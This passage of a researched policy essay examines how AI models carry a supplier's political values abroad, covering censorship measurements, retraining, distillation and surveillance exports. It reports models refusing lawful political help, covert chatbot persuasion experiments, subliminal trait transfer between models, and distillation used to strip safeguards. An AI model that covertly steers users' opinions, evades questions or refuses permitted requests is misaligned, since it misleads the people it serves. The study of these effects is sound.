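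Pretraining can carry a government's influence into other countries' models too. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found that five American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. Omissions are harder to detect. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained the base model behind R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have removed much of the material on protests from the Chinese web. Retraining can teach a model to stop refusing questions about a protest, but the model still won't be able to answer them accurately if its training data never covered that protest.

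Most of the political control in R1 seems to have come after pretraining. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, found almost no official framing in R1-Zero but some of the heaviest in R1-0528. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model but did not train R1-Zero on example answers. This is only one pair of models, and they differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show which later stage mattered most. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". If that is right, an importer can change a lot without training a new model from scratch, but shouldn't expect to find a neutral model underneath.

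### How much Chinese models hold back

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

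Errors like that could come from a weak model as easily as from censorship. But the gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that politics explains much of it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model from before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive because ChatGLM also came from a university.

Most of the models in that comparison date from 2023. Liu and colleagues tested newer ones by asking for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. When asked in English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but only directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

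For an importer, the 24% may matter more than the 86%, because a citizen of Kenya or Chile is more likely to want help with a petition at home than with one in Shanghai. The four American models refused none of the foreign requests. The Chinese models were also stricter about organising people than about opinions, refusing 60% of requests to organise and 33% of requests to express a view across all settings. They refused more than half of the requests to organise *in support of* a government. A trade union or a local campaign could therefore be refused help because of a rule that Chinese developers probably adopted with Chinese politics in mind.

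Counting refusals also misses answers that avoid a request without openly refusing it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers did this, compared with 2% in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such evasion "soft" censorship, as opposed to "hard" censorship.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1's censorship is mostly soft and remains in the version anyone can download. The researchers collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three American models classified as harmless. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97% of cases, and openly refused in only 3%. Because the researchers kept only questions that triggered censorship, the collection can't be used to estimate how often a typical user would encounter it. They also found a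 flaw in an older set of 1,156 questions about China. Many of those questions asked for something harmful, so OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. A high refusal rate on that set therefore would not prove political censorship.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has run its own tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were modest. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

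In a later test with more questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). Scores from the two tests are not comparable. Independent evidence is also desirable because NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American AI exports, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Pan and Xu's results support the same conclusion as NIST's.

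NIST's figures suggest that a Spanish-speaking country has little to worry about with Kimi, but other tests had conflicting results. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, reports that three Chinese chatbots, given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Different models and questions could explain the difference. The subject of the questions also matters. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine largely accurately in English and Ukrainian but repeated Kremlin talking points in several Russian answers, though the audit had only seven questions. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, but that test covered only ten claims.

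The official service can be more open or more restrictive than the downloaded weights. Colville and colleagues compared Kimi K2 Thinking on Moonshot's international website with a copy on Hugging Face. The copy's answers stayed close to the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The website, which could search the internet, gave balanced answers to some of these questions and cited groups such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to answer, then stopped and showed a refusal. A ministry that downloads Kimi would therefore avoid the filter but lose the searches that probably improved some answers. The choice of host also matters, since R1-0528 answered one question about Uyghur culture differently on different companies' servers.

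CNAS (2026) claims that alignment with the Communist Party "is deepening with every new model". Qwen fits this pattern. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. But Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was no more censored in Chinese than DeepSeek's R1-0528, from May. The trend probably varies between developers, so an importer has to test the version it plans to use.

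### Slant in American models

The American models tested by Liu and colleagues also treated political requests differently by country. They refused 23% of the requests set in China but none of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Their developers may have been trying to protect users from arrest, or training may have made the models more cautious about politics in China. Either way, a dissident in China would get less help from these models than an activist in a democracy.

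*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models refused questions about political figures, asked in the six official languages of the United Nations. The Russian models refused far more often in Russian. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, while the web version of Gemini refused more overall because of its safety filters. Some of these refusals were harmless, since replies claiming no knowledge of a politician also counted as refusals.

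On domestic American politics, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* found that three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were much more likely to refuse to write election disinformation in the voice of a right-wing person than a left-wing one. Refusing was reasonable in both cases, so the slant is in the difference in refusal rates. All three models are now old, and the result may not hold for their successors.

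Other differences do not follow national lines. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crises to respond to. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen2 leaned towards escalation, but so did Google's Gemini and a small Llama model, while GPT-4o was more restrained. A foreign ministry that wanted cautious advice would therefore learn little from the developer's nationality.

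Evidence about Chinese and American models is hard to compare because Beijing suppresses particular events, which researchers can list and test for, while there is no official list of what American developers leave out. A test built from Chinese censorship records will detect Chinese censorship but may miss an American assumption about religion, guns or family life that an Indonesian user would notice immediately. A low score for American models on these tests therefore shows that they lack the Chinese government's rules, not that they are neutral.

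### What Perplexity's retraining changed

Perplexity called its retrained version of R1 "R1 1776", after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Its experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company trained the model on answers to about 40,000 prompts, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. It then tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged whether the answers were evasive or "overly sanitized" (Perplexity's *R1 1776*). The retraining did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities.

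Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 on their own set of 10,030 questions, and it refused none of them. But two judges rated only about 42% and 38% of its answers as factually accurate. It is unclear how much of the inaccuracy was leftover propaganda, because nearly 90% of the questions came from Reddit and Twitter posts, and many such questions probably have no single correct answer.

China Media Project's test was much smaller but showed more about what had survived retraining. Besides its answer on Taiwan, the model said in Chinese that the government had done an excellent job on human rights in Xinjiang, and it accused foreign critics of trying to interfere in China's affairs. Neither answer is evasive, so a test that mainly checks for refusals and vagueness could pass a model that confidently states the official position.

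Retraining therefore removed the open refusals more thoroughly than it removed the official point of view, and it worked better in English than in Chinese. A country that uses Chinese as a working language, such as Singapore, would have reason to care about the weaker results in Chinese. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes another altered version of R1, whose makers report that it answers sensitive questions without refusing and keeps most of its benchmark performance. That report is also mainly about refusals.

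Retraining can just as easily push a model towards a government's views. In research described by Fortune, researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on only 6,400 state-scripted Chinese news items. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time, compared with about half if the training had made no difference. The researchers had picked Llama 2 because its earlier training had included little or no such material. A university department could collect 6,400 examples, so a determined importer probably does not need a large budget to shift a model's answers on a chosen subject.

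### Old answers that come back

Compressing a model can also partly undo such changes. Many organisations compress, or *quantize*, models to run them on cheaper hardware. Colville and colleagues cite research by Rager and colleagues in which models that outsiders had modified to remove Chinese censorship began censoring again after compression. A ministry could approve the full version of a retrained model and then install a compressed version that behaves differently.

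A spelling mistake can have the same effect. The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, on DeepSeek's V3 with technical help from DeepSeek. When Colville and colleagues asked it in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", it gave a balanced answer. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. Retraining probably changes answers only to questions that resemble the new examples.

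NurAI is one of several models for Asian or Gulf users that Colville and colleagues tested for inherited rules.

| Model | Built on | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| NurAI, Malaysia | DeepSeek V3 | Islamic guidance in Malay and Indonesian; Chinese official positions on Xinjiang |
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4, Singapore | Qwen3 | Chinese official positions in some languages but not in others |
| ABEJA, Japan | Qwen2.5 | Chinese official positions on Xinjiang and religious freedom |
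| K2-Think, United Arab Emirates | Qwen2.5 | Facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen in English; doubts about the same facts in Arabic |

Zetrix changed the values it marketed in NurAI and apparently left others alone. The model's answers on gay rights came from its makers' own aims. Its English answers described the suffering of gay people in Malaysia and Indonesia, while its Malay and Indonesian answers told them to "turn towards Allah". But NurAI would not recommend any exchange programme for preserving Uyghur culture. Its users are unlikely to have asked for that refusal, since Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy on behalf of the Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim. When Colville and colleagues asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, NurAI answered that the Islamic perspective recognises the One-China principle.

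The Emirati model's answers about Yemen favor its own government rather than China's. Its makers may have trained it to defend their government, or it may have learned the government's position from Arabic sources. Indian companies that built on DeepSeek also released models that refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. These cases support the view that importers set the values, but they also show that a model can gain new political restrictions on top of the old ones.

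ABEJA's model is the clearest case of a retrained model inheriting behavior from the original. In one test, it answered that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". When testers used only the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan and China both claim, it answered that Japan occupies them. When they added the Chinese name, it called the islands Chinese territory. Japan's economy ministry has given ABEJA 100 million yen in grants.

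Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese ones, and found none completely free of official framing. Their method was qualitative. They usually repeated a question three times if they doubted the first answer, and did not measure how often ordinary users would encounter a problem. They also tested a compressed copy of the Singaporean model, so compression may have brought back some of what they found. The evidence shows that inherited rules can survive local adaptation, but not how common this is.

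There is even less evidence for African languages. Colville and colleagues mention Uganda's Sunflower as a derivative of Qwen but do not report testing it. Qwen3's English refusals might reappear in Luganda, or training on Ugandan languages might have weakened them. It is also unclear whether the makers of Sunflower or the four models in the table checked for inherited rules before release.

### Why importers leave rules in place

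Skilled teams can rework a model fairly quickly. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, turned two Qwen models into its own Thomson models in three months, including data collection, several kinds of training, human testing and safety studies. It expects later rounds to take less time. But its aim was to improve the models' performance on professional work, and it has far more money and data than most ministries. An agency without such a team has to hire one or trust whoever supplies the model.

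Suppliers do not always retrain the models either. In January 2025 Nvidia began to offer R1 through its own software for businesses, at $4,500 per chip per year. China Media Project tested the trial version and found no sign of retraining. The model called Taiwan's "reunification" with China unstoppable, although Nvidia depends on Taiwan's chip industry. Nvidia says trustworthy AI is a "shared responsibility", which leaves customers to adapt the model's political answers themselves.

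European law may discourage retraining. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that only uses a model has lighter duties than one that provides it, and Colville and colleagues explain that a user who substantially retrains or rebrands a model takes on a provider's duties. A small firm can therefore save money and paperwork by leaving a Chinese model as it is. Customers further down the supply chain may not know which model a product is built on, because the loose licences on many Chinese models do not require developers to name it.

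Rules that make a model leave information out are the hardest to remove, because someone has to notice the omission first. When Colville and colleagues asked Kimi's website for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, it recommended a study tour of southern Xinjiang first in all six attempts, a tour they link to Chinese government messaging. A teacher reading that answer would see a helpful list with a university's name on it. When they asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no figure and praised the government's swift response.

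A little arithmetic shows why ordinary testing misses such things. Suppose a rule affects one in every thousand questions that citizens ask. If a ministry tests 100 typical questions, the chance that none of them triggers the rule is

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. It would need roughly 3,000 questions to bring that chance down to 5%, and reviewers who knew enough about each subject to recognise a slanted answer. Testers can do better by choosing sensitive subjects on purpose, as Perplexity did with its 300 topics, but then they find only what they thought to look for. Most ministries have little reason to try. A tax office whose chatbot never discusses China may reasonably decide that the job isn't worth the money.

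Officials will probably find and change a model's answers about their own president, borders and religion. They are much less likely to correct its answers about another country's minorities.

### If the weights stop coming

All of this depends on access to the weights, which may become harder to get. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (October 2026), Fedasiuk predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Colville and colleagues had expected the opposite, calling a change of course "unthinkable" after Xi Jinping promised in November 2025 to expand cooperation on open-source AI.

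An end to Chinese open-weight releases is still only a forecast, but safety is one possible reason for Beijing to reconsider them. NIST (2026) notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. An importer can therefore remove political refusals, but a criminal can also remove refusals to help with weapons. DeepSeek has acknowledged that open models face the more severe risk, which grows as models become more capable. But open weights have won Chinese companies much of their foreign following, and K3's licence lets Moonshot earn money from them.

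If it happened, importers would keep the copies they already have, but those would fall behind newer models. The makers of small national models might be little affected at first. ABEJA's model has about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a ban that covered only the strongest models would leave others like it available. Importers could also switch to open-weight American models, as Ukraine has with Gemma, but they would then have a different developer's choices to examine.

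The loss would be greater for a company that wanted the best Chinese model. It would be in the same position as a customer of a closed American model. Zetrix had DeepSeek's help even though anyone could download the model it used. If the model had not been downloadable, Zetrix would also have needed DeepSeek's permission.

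## Whether a model's influence outlasts its use

Some of a model's effects may remain after a ministry stops using it. Officials may keep opinions they picked up from it, the reports they wrote with it stay on file, and developers may have trained later models on its output. A supplier's values could therefore last in a country where it no longer has customers.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

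A writing assistant can influence people who never ask it about politics. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

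*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments by the same group, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with one key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted less among people who only read the assistant's arguments as a list. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, but their opinions also shifted.

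In the second experiment, researchers measured people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Telling people that the assistant was biased made no difference, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. About three quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But the researchers measured opinions again soon after people finished writing, so the half-point shift may have disappeared by the following week.

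*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an assistant can influence people who think they are in control. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from what a biased assistant offered. An official who drafts a report this way could agree with every sentence and still leave out an argument she would have thought of without the assistant.

An AI assistant can influence writing abroad even if nobody gives it a political aim. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied 118 people from India and the United States and found that AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. The experiment compared writing with and without suggestions, so it does not show whether the Indian participants kept the style after they stopped using the assistant. However, the texts they wrote with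 it would keep that style. A textbook or a set of official guidelines can stay in use for years after its author switches to another assistant, and developers may collect it as training data for the next model.

### How long a change of mind lasts

Two papers measured how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. Among those who talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that only 14% of the AI's effect remained when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. One study in that paper compared Claude with professional fundraisers for Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the fundraisers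 had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

In those experiments, participants had agreed to discuss the subject with a chatbot meant to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a foreign supplier could do in secret. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

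Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The hidden campaign had few chances to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Repetition did not seem to help. Weekly surveys showed no cumulative effect, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

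The effect may also have faded within days. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. These groups differed in how they used the chatbot, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. These conversations moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a chatbot's influence can last for weeks if people discuss a subject with it at length.

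Suppose all 10 million voters in a country used a chatbot with such hidden instructions. A shift of 1 point would be 100,000 votes, which could decide a close election, although the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect on votes could be zero. If the country then stopped using the chatbot and 14% of the effect remained some months later, about 14,000 people would still hold a different opinion on one issue. That would fall far short of a lasting change in national values. But these participants were adults, and the longest campaign ran for eight weeks, so we can infer little from these results about a child who learns history from the same chatbot for ten years.

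A supplier that tried this would also risk losing customers. Users of the biased chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as other users during the experiment.

People may resist a model's influence more if they know whose views they are hearing. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was less persuasive when they had first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The warnings about the writing assistant may have failed because they did not link its bias to an opponent. A Taiwanese user who knows that a chatbot runs on a Chinese model may therefore discount what it writes about Taiwan, but this does not protect users when the product's maker does not name the model.

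### Models that learn from people who learned from models

Opinions might last longer if models and people kept passing them back and forth. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people take ideas from the models, and developers then train the next models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop reinforces users' existing beliefs until the alternatives disappear.

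There is experimental evidence that people pick up a model's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased.

Qiu and colleagues describe the whole loop with a mathematical model. A group of users and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each makes new observations, which contain random errors. The AI combines its observations with the users' beliefs, and each user combines their own observations with the AI's answer. The users do not realise that the AI's answer already contains their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The group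 settles on a false belief when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating somebody else's belief as being as reliable as one's own.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the left side is 1.21. Each time confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, it grows by 21%. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so the growing confidence outweighs them, and errors from the early rounds determine what everyone believes. With both weights at 0.09, the left side is 0.81, so old opinions fade and the group finds the right answer.

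Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person shrinks as a group grows, so even a chatbot with millions of users may not easily meet the condition. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the left side reduces to λ₂. The false belief would then take hold only if users trusted the AI more than their own observations.

The belief that takes hold in this model also comes from users' early mistakes, not from the supplier. The loop would spread an exporter's values only if the AI learned mostly from people in the exporting country and then passed their views on to users elsewhere. That is plausible for an American AI trained mostly on American data, but the theory does not cover that case.

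The false belief also does not survive by itself in this model. Users form their beliefs afresh in each round from their own observations and the AI's latest answer, so if the AI disappears, they immediately return to their own evidence. A replacement AI could preserve the old belief only if it learned from the users before they changed their minds. The experiments on persuasion suggest that real people change back more slowly, which would give the next AI more time to learn from them.

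The same equations apply when people use several models. Suppose users divide their trust equally between two models that both learn from all of them. Each model has half the influence, but there are two, so the condition for lock-in stays the same. If the models instead learn from separate groups of users, each loop contains half as many people, which halves the left side of the condition. Using several suppliers therefore gives less protection when they all learn from the same public. It should help more with subjects where the models disagree. Somebody who asks both a Chinese and an American model about Taiwan will probably notice the difference, but won't notice an assumption both models share.

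Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a debating forum. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the group's views. Over 200 rounds, their opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. This shows that such a loop can remove disagreement. But the instructions told the simulated people to consult the authority and how far to trust it, and they received no new evidence that might have changed their minds. GPT-4.1-Nano's own leanings could also have pulled everyone in the same direction.

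Their evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. But over the whole period, variety in these subjects fell among GPT-4's users and rose among GPT-3.5's.

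They also followed the most active 1% of users. Variety fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main measure was not.

A new version of ChatGPT differs from the old one in many ways besides the newer human data. It may be better at programming, for example, and attract people who rarely write about religion. A change in the trend when a new version is released therefore can't show that the feedback loop caused it. The messages are also a poor guide to beliefs, because people can hold strong views on abortion and use a chatbot only for their homework. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why variety fell. They suggest that AI companies could run a better test by giving different users different versions at random.

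### What one model passes to another

Developers can also pass values from one model to another directly. In *distillation*, they train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. If the teacher's answers include refusals or a political slant, the student may learn those too. Developers can look for such answers and remove them, but some traits also pass through data that seem unrelated to those traits, which researchers call *subliminal learning*.

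van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment that made the effect known and extended it to politicians. They instructed a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to love a particular politician, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They checked that its output contained only numbers and trained a second copy of Qwen on 10,000 of these lists. When the teacher loved Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers about its favourite politician. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of Qwen did so in about 0.06%. The effect was weaker with chess moves than with numbers, and Mistral's model Ministral showed almost none.

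The effect depends heavily on how similar the two models are. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any comparison student did, and measured how much the preference had risen in those cases.

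| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

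Other tests also found little or no transfer between model families through numbers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that favored cats wrote a million lists of numbers. After training on these lists, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model named them in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

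Importers therefore have most reason to worry about hidden traits when they train one copy of a model on the output of another copy. Moving to a different family of models should remove most traits passed on through numerical data. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and Tang and colleagues both cite experiments in which traits crossed between families through filtered prose. Those results are more relevant to developers who distil a rival's model, because they usually want its explanations and code. However, researchers planted the preferences in these experiments on purpose, and a preference such as a love of cats is much simpler than a developer's position on free speech.

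### American answers in Chinese models

American officials worry that Chinese models will spread Chinese values abroad, but distillation could also put American influence into those models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a Qwen model further. In another, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Someone who uses such a model in Indonesian may be reading answers modelled partly on OpenAI's.

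Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mostly to copy its abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools. But Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to train its own in a Chinese content policy. Anthropic expects distilled models to lose its safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons, so a developer can copy a rival model's abilities without its restrictions.

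The American and Chinese governments disagree about how much distillation goes on. In September 2026, three American agencies said that distillation campaigns "form the core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, and had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

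Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out. That count leaves out the few days in June before Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, but it was still a short time to copy a model. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe, since Chinese companies also do serious research of their own.

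These accounts are about abilities, and none of them measures whether American values transferred too. The tests of Chinese models suggest that any such influence is limited, because those models still refuse political requests that American ones accept. American influence is more likely on subjects that Beijing does not regulate, such as how to comfort a grieving friend or how firmly to advise against a risky investment. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Washington is now trying to stop distillation. If Washington succeeds, American answers will also have one fewer way to reach people who use Chinese models.

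## Whether rules and institutions follow the technology

Laws and official habits can outlast a model more easily than opinions can, because somebody has to act to change them. When Mauritius bought a Huawei "Safe City" system, which links street cameras to police command centres, it also acquired a rule about what its government tells citizens. The contract required the police and the national telecoms company to invoke confidentiality if civil society groups asked about it. Carter and Carter give this example in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* and note that Chinese infrastructure contracts routinely contain such clauses.

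### How a rule could travel with a product

Contracts are the most direct way to export rules along with technology, but loans can do it too, since a lender can attach conditions. China's Exim Bank subsidises Huawei's sales to security agencies, and Trump's export order makes loans, guarantees and political risk insurance available for American AI packages (Federal Register). But cheap credit changes how a country governs AI only if the lender asks for that, and the order sets no conditions on the buyer's laws.

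Training costs much less than equipment. Education is Huawei's second most common type of project abroad, but it accounts for only 0.01% of the money. IRI's *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (2024) covers courses in surveillance technology from Huawei and two other Chinese companies, and police training in Ecuador. In Uganda, Huawei engineers shared an office with the police and helped them intercept the messages of Bobi Wine, a leading opponent of the president.

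Technical standards can also contain political rules. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. A foreign regulator that used this benchmark to approve models would also be applying China's political judgements.

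Exporters can also advise on new laws, as Trump's order directs American diplomats to do. Finally, local companies may support rules that suit them. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan firms that meet EU rules in order to sell to Europe will lobby for the same rules at home, so that their competitors face the same costs. A local reseller that had adapted its business to American or Chinese requirements would have a similar motive.

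### Facial recognition and political unrest

The best data on whether government practices follow imported technology come from trade in surveillance equipment. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in facial recognition technology from 2008 to 2021, compiled from company announcements and news reports. Among the 100 largest economies, China had 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57.

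Rich countries buy more advanced technology of every kind, so a simple count of deals could hide a political pattern. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance deals with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots. In simplified form, they estimated each exporter's bias as

bias = (Aₛ − Dₛ) − (Aₒ − Dₒ)

where A is the chance that an autocracy or weak democracy buys from that exporter, D is the same chance for a mature democracy, s stands for surveillance technology and o for other advanced goods. After allowing for the buyers' wealth and distance, China's bias was about 22 percentage points. The American figure was −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

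In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest also raised the chance of a deal with a Chinese supplier in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points, although the lower estimate is only marginally significant. The chance did not rise similarly in the years before or after. Mature democracies did not buy more during unrest, and autocracies did not turn to American suppliers in the same way.

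This timing suggests that governments under pressure sought the technology, but its later effect on them is harder to establish. Countries that bought more Chinese systems in years of high unrest saw the quality of their elections decline more between the mid-2000s and about 2020. But American systems had almost the same association with decline. After adjustment for trade, unrest and national income, the estimates were −0.53 for Chinese imports and −0.54 for American ones, though the American figure is less certain. If Chinese ideas about government caused the decline, American systems should not be associated with a decline of the same size.

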